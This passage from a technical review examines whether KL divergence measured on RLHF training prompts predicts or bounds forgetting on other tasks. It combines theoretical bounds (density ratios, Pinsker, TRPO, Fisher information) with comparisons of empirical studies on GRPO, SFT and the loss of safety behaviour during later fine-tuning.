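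The simulation shows how reverse KL can preserve old knowledge, but it doesn't model how a change on one prompt affects other prompts. It has only one output distribution and no prompts, so old and new knowledge compete for the same probability. In a language model, each prompt has its own output distribution, and a change on one prompt harms another through the shared weights. The team calls the setting simplified and says that the role of on-policy data still needs theoretical work. Even in the simulation, the policy begins to forget under reverse KL when the new hump is far from where the policy started.

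The experiments on data freshness are better evidence. In one form of SFT, the team sampled five responses per prompt from the initial model, kept the correct ones and trained on them for two epochs. The model forgot severely, even though it was trained on its own earlier answers. When the team sampled new responses at the start of each epoch, forgetting was mild or absent, and accuracy on the new task matched or exceeded that of ordinary SFT.

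The first of these results is hard to explain under the predictor view. Filtering a model's own answers in this way gives the KL-minimal distribution, and SFT on KL-minimal labels caused the least forgetting in ParityMNIST. One possible explanation is that a few long responses represent their distribution poorly, so a model that fits them closely can move far from it. Drawing new samples each epoch would correct for this.

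Both views credit on-policy data, but for different reasons. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the benefit to the small divergence, while the Princeton team attributes it to the sampling itself and doubts that the divergence reliably indicates how much a model forgets.

### Updates that shrink to zero

Lai and colleagues agree that the KL penalty is not the main protection, although their training became unstable without it. Their explanation rests on which prompts produce an update. GRPO gives response $i$ the advantage

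$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the response's reward, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for all responses to the same prompt. If two responses out of eight are correct, with rewards of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, each correct one gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight earn the same reward, the prompt causes no update. SFT, by contrast, keeps pushing the model towards the given answer even when it already answers well or the question is far beyond it. Lai and colleagues argue that these unnecessary updates are what damage old skills.

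They offer this as an empirical account and did not measure interference between tasks directly. One of their results is hard to reconcile with this account. When they removed the prompts on which the model never succeeded, which they regard as a source of noise, average forgetting rose from 2.3 points to 4.5.

*Retaining by Doing* disputes the account using results from REINFORCE, which has no advantage estimate. Models trained with REINFORCE learned the new tasks less well than those trained with GRPO, but generally forgot similarly little. The exception was an instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which lost 7.7 points on other tasks under REINFORCE and 3.4 under GRPO.

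That test counts against the particular formula but not against the broader idea of selective updates. Under REINFORCE with rewards of 0 and 1, a prompt with only wrong answers also causes no update. A prompt with only correct answers causes none on average, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=0.$$

This identity requires the responses to come from the current policy. Selective updating may therefore be one way on-policy sampling protects old skills, and Lai and colleagues describe selective updating as inherent to policy-gradient methods. The two explanations are probably closer than they appear.

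Lai and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning against replay. They trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model on three tasks in sequence and measured the average drop from each task's best score. The drop was 4.4 points with SFT, 2.8 with SFT and 25% replayed data, and 0.4 with GRPO and no replay. Replaying old data helped SFT, but switching to GRPO helped more. They did not test GRPO with replay, so it remains unclear whether replay would also help on-policy training.

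### What each view predicts

The three views differ on the effects of changes a developer could make to an RLHF run. The table gives the strongest version of each view, though more than one could be partly right. The on-policy column also mostly applies to Lai and colleagues' account, except that under it, narrowing the prompts would matter if it changed how often responses to the same prompt earn different rewards.

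| Change to the run | Predictor view | Coverage view | On-policy view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise β | Forgetting falls as the divergence on training prompts falls | Losses shrink on tasks like the training prompts and persist elsewhere | Forgetting barely changes |
| Narrow the training prompts | Forgetting changes only if the divergence on those prompts does | Forgetting rises even at the same divergence | Forgetting barely changes while responses come from the current model |
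| Move the penalty to other prompts | Forgetting rises if the divergence on training prompts rises | Forgetting falls on tasks like the newly penalised prompts | Forgetting barely changes |

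## What a KL value on one set of prompts can guarantee on another

The predictions in this table are about what usually happens. Whichever view is right, proofs can settle most of the narrower question of what a KL value guarantees. A KL value measured on the training prompts bounds how far the policy can move on any prompt that appears in training, though the bound weakens as the prompt becomes rarer. It gives no bound on prompts that never appear, and how far the policy moves on those depends on how the model's parameters link them to the training prompts.

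### Prompts that appear in training

Let $D$ be the distribution of training prompts, as before, and let $D'$ be the distribution of prompts in some other set, such as the requests that a coding assistant receives. Let $M$ be the largest density ratio between the two:

$$M=\max_x\frac{D'(x)}{D(x)}.$$

If $M$ is 3, no prompt is more than three times as common in the other set as in training. With $\mathrm{KL}(x)$ as the divergence on prompt $x$,

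$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D'}[\mathrm{KL}(x)]=\sum_x D(x)\,\frac{D'(x)}{D(x)}\,\mathrm{KL}(x)\;\le\;M\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[\mathrm{KL}(x)].$$

Replacing every ratio with $M$ cannot lower the sum, because no divergence is negative. The proof uses nothing else, so the bound holds for forward and reverse KL, any policy and any training method. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) use the same step in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* to bound how far a policy trained from one distribution of starting situations can fall short of the best policy on another. They call the largest ratio the distribution mismatch coefficient.

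Suppose 1% of the training prompts are code, and the other set contains only these code prompts, in the same relative proportions. Each code prompt is then 100 times as common in the other set, so $M$ is 100. If the average KL in training is 5 nats, the average on code is at most 500. A policy can reach this limit by averaging 500 nats on code and zero on everything else. An average of 104 nats on code and 4 on everything else also gives a training average of 5.

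| Share of training prompts | $M$ | Highest KL on them if the training average is 5 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 50 |
| 4% | 25 | 125 |
| 1% | 100 | 500 |
| One prompt in InstructGPT's list of 31,144 | 31,144 | 155,720 |
| None | Infinite | No limit |

The rows for 4% and 1% roughly cover the possible share of languages other than English in InstructGPT's data. A 500-token response would need one nat of divergence per token to reach 500 nats, which would be a drastic change. The training average does not rule out such a change, but that does not make it likely.

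If only 30% of a service's requests are code and the rest resemble the other training prompts, $M$ falls to 30 and the average KL across all requests is at most 150 nats. But $M$ can be much larger than the category shares suggest. If the code prompts in training are short Python questions and users send long C++ files, the ratio for the C++ files may be very large even though both count as code.

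A gentler version replaces the largest ratio with a typical one. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* measures a shift in prompts by the root mean square of the density ratio over the original prompts, and uses it to limit how much a reward model's errors can grow on new ones. The same step (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality) applied to the policy's divergence gives

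$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D'}[\mathrm{KL}(x)]\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\!\left[\left(\tfrac{D'(x)}{D(x)}\right)^{2}\right]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\mathrm{KL}(x)^2\big]}.$$

If code makes up 1% of training prompts, the first factor is 10 instead of 100. If every training prompt has a KL of 5 nats, the bound is 50. If the average is still 5 nats but all the divergence is on code, the second factor rises from 5 to 50 and the bound is 500 again. Developers can get a tighter bound from this version only if they know how the divergence varies between prompts, which they can't tell from the average they usually log.

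### Prompts that never appear in training

If a prompt is in the other set but not in the training set, the denominator of its density ratio is zero and $M$ is infinite. According to *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022), the mismatch between the training distribution and another distribution is finite if and only if the training distribution gives nonzero probability to everything that can occur in the other.

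A KL value on the training prompts cannot by itself bound drift on other prompts. A policy could match the reference on every training prompt, giving a training KL of zero, and still answer every other prompt with gibberish. Any theorem that bounds drift on unseen prompts must also assume something about the model or how its developers trained it.

Covering every possible prompt would not give a useful bound either. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ prompts of ten tokens. If the training prompts were spread evenly over all of them, $M$ would be finite but could be as large as $10^{47}$.

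New requests of the same kind as the training prompts are also missing from the list, but a statistical argument helps with these. If developers draw the list at random from some source, the average KL over the list should be close to the average over the whole source. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* makes this precise for log-ratios clipped to a fixed range. With 31,144 independent prompts and clipping at 50 nats, the same reasoning puts the two clipped averages within about 0.8 nats of each other, with 95% probability. Sampling more responses to each prompt does not make up for having too few prompts.

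The figure of 0.8 applies only to a policy chosen before the prompts are drawn. Training fits the policy to the prompts, so the theorem for trained policies needs an extra term. Clipping at 50 nats also hides the large log-ratios that would appear if training badly changed the policy's responses to a code prompt. The guarantee covers only new prompts from the same source, so it does not extend to kinds of requests missing from that source.

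### What 5 nats means on the training prompts themselves

Even where the training average applies directly, 5 nats is a weak constraint. A standard way to turn a KL divergence into a statement about behaviour is Pinsker's inequality, which limits the total variation (TV) between two distributions:

$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\pi_0)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}.$$

Total variation is the largest change in the probability of any set of responses. If it is 0.1 on some prompt, the chance of a correct answer to that prompt cannot have changed by more than ten percentage points. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held et al., 2017) uses Jensen's inequality to show that Pinsker's bound also holds for averages, so the average total variation is at most the square root of half the average KL.

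At 5 nats the formula gives $\sqrt{2.5}$, or 1.58. Probabilities cannot change by more than 1, so the bound is vacuous at any KL of 2 nats or more. A tighter formula would help little, because a KL of 5 nats can allow a change of almost 1. Suppose the reference policy answers a question correctly 99.3% of the time, and training removes every correct answer while keeping the relative probabilities of the wrong ones. The reverse KL is $-\log 0.007$, or about 5 nats. An average of 5 nats is therefore compatible with accuracy falling from 99.3% to zero on every training prompt. A sensible reward would prevent this, but the KL value alone does not rule it out.

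A small KL divergence limits how much average accuracy can change on the prompts where it was measured. If the average KL on the training prompts is 0.02 nats, the trained policy's average accuracy on those prompts is within ten percentage points of the reference policy's, provided that both policies sample their answers. The guarantee does not cover benchmarks that score each policy's most probable answer.

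The two bounds together show how quickly rarity uses up such a guarantee. For code at 1% of training prompts, the average total variation is at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\times100\times0.02}=1,$$

which is vacuous again. To guarantee that accuracy on code stays within ten points, the training average would have to be 0.0002 nats. That is a demanding target for a run that is supposed to change how the model responds.

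### Average against maximum

The theory behind the methods that led to the KL penalty required more than a small average KL divergence. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) introduced TRPO, the algorithm from which PPO descends. TRPO updates a policy in steps and limits the KL divergence between the policy before and after each step. It deals with agents that move through a series of states, the situations in which they must act. In RLHF, the prompt corresponds to the state.

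Their theorem gives a floor for the reward of the new policy $\tilde\pi$:

$$\eta(\tilde\pi)\ge L_\pi(\tilde\pi)-\frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_s\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

Here $\eta$ is the expected total reward, and $L_\pi$ is an estimate of it that assumes the agent still visits the states it visited under the old policy $\pi$. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, and $\epsilon$ is the largest advantage, in absolute value, that any action has over the old policy's average. The last term contains the maximum KL over all states, so a large change in the policy at a single state is enough to make the guarantee useless.

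The algorithm limits the average KL instead of the maximum over states. Schulman and colleagues explain that a separate constraint for every state is impractical, and they call the average a heuristic approximation. They tested the substitution where they could, on the problem of balancing a pole on a moving cart, with a policy of only six parameters. Limiting the maximum led to somewhat slower learning than limiting the average but otherwise had a similar effect. This is reasonable evidence about steps on a small control task, but it is little evidence about drift on inputs outside the task, which the test did not include.

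Language-model researchers have made the same substitution. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) states a version of the theorem with the maximum taken over prompts, then replaces the maximum with a batch average "for tractability". *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also writes the RLHF constraint as an average over prompts. It describes KL control as a hedge that reduces the damage from a flawed reward by limiting how far the policy can move, but an average constraint limits only the average movement across prompts.

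Achiam and colleagues later proved that the average is enough for a weaker guarantee about TRPO. If an update keeps the average KL below $\delta$, the policy's reward can fall by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is now the largest average advantage of the new policy's actions in any state. With Schulman and colleagues' limit of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, this is about 1,400 times $\epsilon$. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the total cannot exceed 100, so the guarantee has content only when $\epsilon$ is below about 0.07.

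This result doesn't carry over to other prompts in RLHF. Achiam and colleagues average the KL divergence over the states that the old policy visits. The new policy visits different states only because it acts differently, so limiting the change in its actions also limits the change in the states. But users choose prompts according to what they need, such as a French translation, so limiting the policy's change doesn't bring their prompts closer to the training prompts.

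The maximum KL over all possible prompts would bound the average KL on any set of prompts. But developers can only take the maximum over prompts they have, and on those prompts the policy that answers unseen prompts with gibberish has a maximum KL of zero.

### No bound, and no movement

Drift can be zero even when there is no bound on it. The clearest case is a lookup-table policy, which stores a separate set of probabilities for each prompt. Agarwal and colleagues give the gradient for such policies, and it is proportional to how often training visits each state. For a single prompt and response, it reduces to $D(x)\,r(x,y)$, the prompt's share of training multiplied by the reward. The gradient of the KL penalty also has the factor $D(x)$. Both gradients are zero for a prompt that never appears in training. Its stored probabilities therefore don't change, and the drift is zero even though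 $M$ is infinite.

In a lookup table, a prompt that appears once in a thousand has reward and penalty gradients that are both a thousand times smaller, so they balance at the same optimum as for a common prompt. Rarity slows the drift, but with enough training the drift on the rare prompt becomes just as large.

Neural networks don't store a separate entry for each prompt, so training also changes their outputs on unseen prompts. *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (Razin, Alexander et al., 2024) studies an intermediate case that allows exact proofs. The policy is a matrix, initialized at zero, that multiplies the state vector to produce an action. Training begins from a few initial states, and many different matrices achieve the lowest possible training cost. These matrices produce the same actions on the training states but can differ arbitrarily on states perpendicular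 to them, which makes them a linear counterpart of the gibberish policy.

The matrix that training finds depends on the states visited. Razin and colleagues prove that the policy never changes on a state perpendicular to every state encountered in training. If the system's dynamics carry the agent in new directions, the policy improves there too. In one system they constructed, training starts from a single state and the system then cycles through all the others. With five dimensions and twenty time steps, their formula limits the remaining error on unseen starting states to about a tenth of what it would be if training had not changed the policy there.

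There is a rough parallel in language models. Each partly written response is a state in which the model chooses the next token, and the KL penalty covers those states too. If an English prompt leads the model to write some Python, the penalty also covers that Python. This is only an analogy, since Razin and colleagues proved their results for linear policies, although their experiments with neural-network controllers showed the same pattern.

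Drift on an unseen prompt also depends on how strongly the prompt uses the shared parameters. Suppose a model answers yes or no, and its log-odds of yes are a weight $w$ multiplied by a number describing the prompt. The number is 1 for a training prompt and 3 for an unseen one, and $w$ starts at zero, so both answers are equally likely. If training raises $w$ to 0.2, the divergence is 0.005 nats on the training prompt and 0.043 on the unseen one. The same update, with the same training KL, would cause no divergence on a prompt whose number is 0.

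### The same step measured on two sets of prompts

The Fisher information matrix extends this calculation to models with many parameters. Let $\delta$ now stand for the change in the parameters since the reference policy. For small changes,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[\mathrm{KL}(x)]\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}F\,\delta,\qquad F=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\,y\sim\pi_0}\big[\nabla\log\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log\pi_0(y\mid x)^{\top}\big].$$

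The formula has no term proportional to $\delta$, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero when $\delta$ is zero. Forward and reverse KL are equal at this level of approximation. Schulman and colleagues use the same formula to relate TRPO to earlier methods, with $F$ averaged over the states that the old policy visits.

The parameters change by the same $\delta$ whatever the prompt, but the divergence on the other set is $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}F'\delta$, where $F'$ is averaged over $D'$ instead of the training prompts. Moving the parameters in a direction that barely changes the model's outputs on the training prompts may change them a lot on $D'$.

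Consider a model with two parameters. On the training prompts $F$ is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.001, and on another task $F'$ is diagonal with entries 0.1 and 10. Training prompts are therefore sensitive to the first parameter, which we can call the steep direction, and almost indifferent to the second, the flat direction. Let the reward gradient $g$ be $(0.1,\,0.001)$ and $\beta$ be 1. Near the reference policy, training maximises

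$$g^{\top}\delta-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\delta^{\top}F\,\delta,$$

and the best step is $\delta=F^{-1}g/\beta=(0.1,\,1)$.

| | Steep direction | Flat direction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training Fisher | 1 | 0.001 | |
| Other-task Fisher | 0.1 | 10 | |
| Reward gradient | 0.1 | 0.001 | |
| Best step | 0.1 | 1 | |
| Reward gained | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| Training KL (nats) | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.0055 |
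| Other-task KL (nats) | 0.0005 | 5 | about 5.0 |

The flat direction provides one eleventh of the reward and almost all of the drift on the other task. Without it, the training KL would be 0.005 instead of 0.0055, a difference too small to notice in a noisy log. The other-task KL would be 0.0005 instead of 5. The exact figure of 5 nats is unreliable because it is too large for a small-step approximation, but it does show that the step has left the region where the other task barely changes, while the training KL still looks negligible.

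Unlike the density ratio, the formula can give a guarantee for prompts that never appear in training. For a small step, the other-task KL is at most $\lambda$ times the training KL, where $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of $F^{-1}F'$. In the example, $\lambda$ is $10/0.001$, or 10,000. If both sets contain the same prompts in different proportions, $\lambda$ is never larger than $M$. But a developer needs $F'$ to calculate $\lambda$, which means choosing the other prompts in advance. The bound is also infinite if some direction has zero Fisher information on the training prompts but not on the other task.

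The example also shows that training KL can predict drift well without giving a useful bound on it. Raising $\beta$ to 2 halves the step and divides both divergences by four, to about 0.0014 and 1.25 nats. The ratio between them is the same at every $\beta$, so a researcher who varied only $\beta$ would find a perfect correlation between training KL and drift on the other task. A different reward would break that correlation. With a reward gradient of $(0.1,\,0)$ and $\beta = 1$, the training KL is still 0.005 nats, but the drift on the other task is ten thousand times smaller.

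The predictor view requires $F'$ to be roughly proportional to $F$ along the directions in which training moves. Whether this holds for English prose and Python is an empirical question about real networks, and Shenfeld and colleagues offer no mechanism that would make it hold.

### What pushes the policy in flat directions

A flat direction allows drift but does not cause it. Suppose that the training Fisher is exactly zero in some direction $v$. Then

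$$v^{\top}F\,v=\mathbb{E}\big[(v\cdot\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x))^2\big]=0,$$

and an average of squares is zero only if every term is zero. A small move along $v$ therefore changes no response probability on any training prompt. The reward gradient along $v$ is an average of the reward multiplied by the same terms, so it is zero as well. Neither the reward nor the penalty affects $v$, and plain gradient ascent leaves it alone, as with the missing entries in the lookup table. Random sampling of responses doesn't change this, because each sampled response also contributes nothing along $v$.

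Nearly flat directions are more dangerous than exactly flat ones. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the reward gradient along a direction with training Fisher $f$ is at most $\sigma\sqrt{f}$, where $\sigma$ is the typical spread of rewards among responses to the same prompt. The penalty's resistance is proportional to $f$ itself, which shrinks faster than its square root. If $F$ is diagonal, as in the example, the best step can therefore be as large as

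$$\frac{\sigma}{\beta\sqrt{f}},$$

and this limit grows as the direction gets flatter, until at exactly zero the push disappears. The example is well inside the limit. A spread in reward of about 0.1 would allow a gradient of 0.003 in the flat direction, three times the one it assumes.

The drift also depends on how long training runs. Under plain gradient ascent with small steps, each direction approaches its best value at a speed proportional to its training Fisher, so the flat direction takes a thousand times as long as the steep one. When the steep direction has covered 99% of its distance, the training KL is 0.0049 nats and the other-task KL is only 0.0006. If training then continues for a thousand times as long, the training KL rises to 0.0055 and the other-task KL to about 4.9. Long before most of the drift occurred, a developer who watched only the training KL would think the policy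 had settled. Stopping early would prevent nearly all of the drift but give up a little reward.

The choice of optimiser can remove that protection. TRPO and the natural gradient multiply the reward gradient by $F^{-1}$, and in the example the result points in the direction of the step $(0.1,\,1)$. Adam, which most language-model training uses, divides each parameter's gradient by that gradient's typical recent size. When gradients keep the same sign, every parameter moves by about the learning rate at each update, however small its gradient is. The flat direction then needs roughly ten times as many updates as the steep one, rather than a thousand times as many.

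Adam can even move a policy along a direction with exactly zero training Fisher, if that direction mixes several parameters. Suppose this flat direction is $(2,-1)$ and the reward gradient is $(0.1,\,0.2)$. The two are perpendicular, so plain gradient ascent does not move the policy along the flat direction. Adam's first update changes both parameters by the same amount, so about a third of the step's length lies along the flat direction. To a close approximation, this part of the step doesn't change the KL on the training prompts, so the penalty does not reverse it.

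When a parameter's gradient is tiny and mostly noise, Adam's rescaling makes the parameter take a random walk with steps of ordinary size. Weight decay also changes parameters that don't affect the model's outputs on the training prompts, because it shrinks all the weights slightly at each update. Rounding in bfloat16 partly counteracts this drift by discarding very small updates.

Weights shared across many kinds of prompt are perhaps the most familiar source of drift, and they can cause it without a flat direction. In the yes-or-no example above, the Fisher information was 0.25 on the training prompt and 2.25 on the unseen one, and the weight change came entirely from ordinary reward on the training prompt.

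The bounds, the lookup-table result, the behaviour of exactly flat directions and, given its assumed matrices, the numbers in the two-parameter example are all derived. It is a conjecture that large language models contain nearly flat directions that matter for code or other languages, and that RLHF pushes the models far along them. This is plausible because a model with billions of parameters, trained with RLHF on a few tens of thousands of prompts, can have many such directions. But the reward gradient might be so small in them that real training runs end long before the drift becomes large. In that case, the training KL could predict forgetting well without bounding it. Only measurements on trained models can show how often that happens.

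## Whether divergence on training prompts tracks forgetting across tasks and models

Several groups have since measured how KL divergence on the training prompts relates to forgetting, many to check the claim in *RL's Razor*, and their results range from close agreement to negative correlations. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the groups compared. On a single new task, the KL divergence usually separates reinforcement learning, which causes little forgetting, from SFT, which causes a lot. It is much worse at predicting differences in forgetting between two SFT runs, between two tasks, or between models with different training histories.

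### Two training methods on one task

An appendix to *Retaining by Doing* gives the KL divergence and the forgetting for eighteen runs. The Princeton team trained Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B on IFEval, MMLU or Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They trained each model on each task in three separate ways: with GRPO, with SFT on answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and with SFT on the model's own correct answers. They estimated forward KL on 100 prompts from the new task's evaluation set, which resemble the training prompts but are not among them. Forgetting was the average fall in accuracy on five other tasks, two of which tested safety.

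| Model and new task | Training | Forward KL | Loss on other tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | SFT on its own answers | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| | SFT on the larger model's answers | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| | GRPO | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | SFT on its own answers | 796.7 | 25.3 |
| | SFT on the larger model's answers | 1,254.7 | 24.2 |
| | GRPO | 70.6 | −0.6 |

GRPO had both the smallest KL and the smallest performance loss in all six combinations of model and task. But between the two forms of SFT, the run with the larger KL lost more performance in only two of the six combinations, both on IFEval. Chance alone would give three on average.

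*GFT* (2026), which proposes a training method of the same name, reports a similar result for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. SFT had the largest KL on the training data and lost the most on two sets of mathematics word problems and on the science part of MMLU. GRPO and the new method had a small KL and kept most of those skills. This is weak support, because the comparison shows only a contrast between SFT and the other two methods, and because *GFT* adopts KL as a proxy for forgetting based on earlier studies.

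Rojas Nunez and colleagues found a counterexample even to this contrast, in which reinforcement learning forgot less than SFT despite a larger KL. They measured forward KL on the old benchmarks themselves, where it should be most informative. However, they tested only Qwen 2.5 3B on science questions and do not give the KL values. They also started reinforcement learning from the SFT model, so its KL includes whatever divergence SFT had already caused.

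They suggest that retention depends on preserving important attention heads. The reinforcement-learning model kept about 68% of the original model's 297 important heads, and the SFT model kept 52%. But they identified those heads on chemistry questions, which belong to the new task, so the overlap is only indirect evidence about older skills.

Their result is consistent with the mathematics, because a bound from KL on an old task's own prompts limits only how far performance can fall. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* proves such a bound for bounded rewards.

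### Two tasks

Across all eighteen runs, the Princeton team found a Pearson correlation of 0.52 between KL and forgetting. A linear fit would therefore explain about 27% of the variation in forgetting, compared with the 71% that Shenfeld and colleagues reported for their language models.

Much of the weakness in the pooled correlation comes from mixing tasks, because KL has a different scale on each. Splitting the eighteen runs by new task gives higher correlations of 0.75 for IFEval, 0.90 for MMLU and 0.90 for Countdown, though each rests on six runs and mostly reflects the gap between GRPO and SFT. GRPO on Countdown moved Llama 70.6 nats without causing forgetting, while SFT on Qwen's own answers moved it only 3.0 nats on MMLU and caused 14 points of forgetting. A developer who set a 3-nat limit based on the MMLU runs would have stopped the Countdown run unnecessarily.

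Response length could explain some of the difference, since a KL in the hundreds must be a sum over whole responses, which grows with their length. Dividing by length would help, but it probably wouldn't fix this comparison. The Countdown responses would have to be more than 23 times as long as the MMLU responses just to make the two runs' KL per token equal. The MMLU prompt also asks the model to reason before answering, which makes so large a difference in length less likely.

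A few extreme values do not explain this result either. Replacing each KL and each loss with its rank, so that 1,254.7 counts only as the largest of eighteen values, gives a correlation of 0.54.

### Few runs and little forgetting

In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, a Cornell team tested the predictor on a different kind of training. They trained finished assistant models on either 5,000 invented news-style passages that change facts about the world (KUP) or 3,226 biomedical documents (BioASQ), using ordinary next-word training and several variants meant to reduce forgetting. They then correlated per-token KL on the training documents with the drops in performance on IFEval and on MATH, a set of competition problems.

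| Model | New documents | Correlation with IFEval loss | Correlation with MATH loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | KUP | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| | BioASQ | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | KUP | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| | BioASQ | −0.55 | −0.40 |

The Cornell team conclude that the result challenges KL as a strong predictor of forgetting, but warn that each correlation comes from only six runs. The warning deserves more weight than the conclusion, because with six points a correlation must exceed 0.81 in size to pass the usual 5% significance test, and none of the eight comes close. The standard 95% interval runs from about −0.52 to 0.93 for the correlation of +0.50, and from about −0.94 to 0.47 for the correlation of −0.55. The true correlation could be the same modest positive value in all eight cases.

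The biomedical documents also caused less forgetting. Across the five fine-tuning variants for which the paper tabulates Qwen's scores, IFEval scores fell by about 5 to 17 points after training on the news passages and by about 3 to 9 points after training on the biomedical documents. Random variation between runs would hide a real relationship more easily in the narrower biomedical range.

Each run has only one KL value on its training data, so even with more runs, that value could not show which skills lose the most. Ordinary fine-tuning on the news passages cost Qwen 25 points on MATH, 15 on IFEval and 9 on code, but only about 1.5 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. The Cornell team found a better guide to each skill's loss in how much that skill had improved when the raw pretrained model was trained into an assistant. Across the seven benchmarks, that earlier gain correlated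 with the later loss at 0.83 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.98 for Llama.

The six GRPO runs in the Princeton table are the closest to RLHF, which trains on the model's own responses. They show so little forgetting that it is hard to test whether KL tracks it. Their KL ranged from 0.4 to 70.6, but their performance losses all lay between −0.6 and 1.6 points. The correlation between KL and loss in these runs is −0.65, which probably means nothing, since differences this small are hard to tell from noise. The strong correlations elsewhere in the table come from comparing GRPO with SFT, so they don't show whether a developer choosing between two on-policy runs should prefer the one with the smaller KL.

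### The same divergence from different starting models

The relationship between divergence and forgetting is smoother when researchers keep the task fixed and vary the training settings. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) first used GRPO to teach Mistral and four sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 3 to 32 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests. They then fine-tuned each model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, using three learning rates and one or two passes through the data. They did this with and without LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

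Safety and general helpfulness scores both fell as the per-token KL from the model before fine-tuning rose. At around 0.3 nats per token, helpfulness nearly collapsed in every model. The larger models kept more of both at the same KL, so a threshold set using a small model would be too strict for a large one.

This test favours the predictor because raising the learning rate or training for longer tends to increase both the divergence and the damage, much as varying only $\beta$ gave a perfect correlation in the two-parameter example above. The tested range also matters. In a wider set of 48 settings for Mistral, most runs ended between 0.02 and 0.3 nats per token, above the 0.01 in the earlier example (5 nats over 500 tokens).

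Sabbaghi and colleagues also show that the damage at a given KL depends on how the model was trained before fine-tuning. They propose FRPO, a variant of GRPO that penalises low-reward responses more heavily during the original safety training. Across the 48 settings, models trained with FRPO kept higher safety scores than models trained with plain GRPO, including at small KL.

Their argument for the method explains why this can happen. Suppose that later training may move the policy by up to $\rho$ nats of KL, averaged over the prompts on which the old reward is measured. For small $\rho$, the lowest average reward that any such policy can have is approximately

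$$\mathbb{E}[r]-\sqrt{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(r)},$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(r)$ is the variance of the reward among the original policy's responses. A skill with more variable results can therefore lose more at the same KL. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a KL of 0.02 nats allows a policy that is right half the time to lose ten percentage points. A policy that is right 99% of the time can lose only about 2.6 (the small-step formula gives 2). These are the worst cases, and the actual loss depends on the direction in which training moves the policy.

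One of their experiments is much closer to RLHF than the others described here. They trained Mistral models with GRPO on 15,000 general requests, using a learned reward model for helpfulness, and adjusted $\beta$ so that every model ended at roughly the same KL from its starting point. The models still lost different amounts of safety, depending on their earlier training. They also gave longer responses, and more detailed answers to harmful requests. Because KL was nearly constant across models, the experiment can't show how well it predicts forgetting, but it does show that something other than KL also affects forgetting.

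### Different quantities with the same name

The groups also measured KL in different directions, with the Princeton team using forward KL and Sabbaghi and colleagues using reverse KL. Forward KL rises far more than reverse KL when a policy stops giving responses it used to give, which can easily happen when SFT on another model's answers changes how it writes. The two directions predicted forgetting almost equally well in ParityMNIST, but that task has only ten possible answers, so they have much less room to differ there than in free text.

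The studies differ more in where they measured divergence. The Princeton team used unseen prompts from the new task, the Cornell team used the training documents, and Rojas Nunez and colleagues used the old benchmarks. In Sabbaghi and colleagues' formulas, divergence is averaged over the same prompts as the reward they want to protect. If their plotted values follow that definition, the smooth curves support the view that divergence on training prompts predicts forgetting only where the training prompts would give similar values.

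Apart from the helpfulness experiment, the later training in all these studies used SFT, next-word training on documents or a reward based on answers that a program can check. A learned reward model can push a policy towards longer answers or a more agreeable tone on almost every prompt. This shift might raise the KL without harming any skill, or it might spread to unrelated tasks more readily than a narrow mathematical skill does. The drop in benchmark scores that Ouyang and colleagues reported shows that RLHF can cause forgetting, but not whether runs with a larger KL forgot more.

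### An experiment that could decide the matter

A decisive test would use many RLHF runs that start from one reference policy and differ in their training prompts. One group might train only on English writing requests, a second might add 1% code, and a third 10%. Within each group, researchers would vary $\beta$, the learning rate and the training length until the groups covered the same range of KL. Some runs should use a second reward model. All runs should train on the model's own responses, so that the difference between SFT and reinforcement learning can't produce the correlation between KL and forgetting.

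For every run, the researchers would record both directions of KL, per token and per response, on new prompts from that run's training mix. They would record the same values on separate sets of code, mathematics and non-English prompts, and measure accuracy on each set before and after training. About sixty runs would be a sensible minimum, since an observed correlation of 0.5 would then have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.28 to 0.67.

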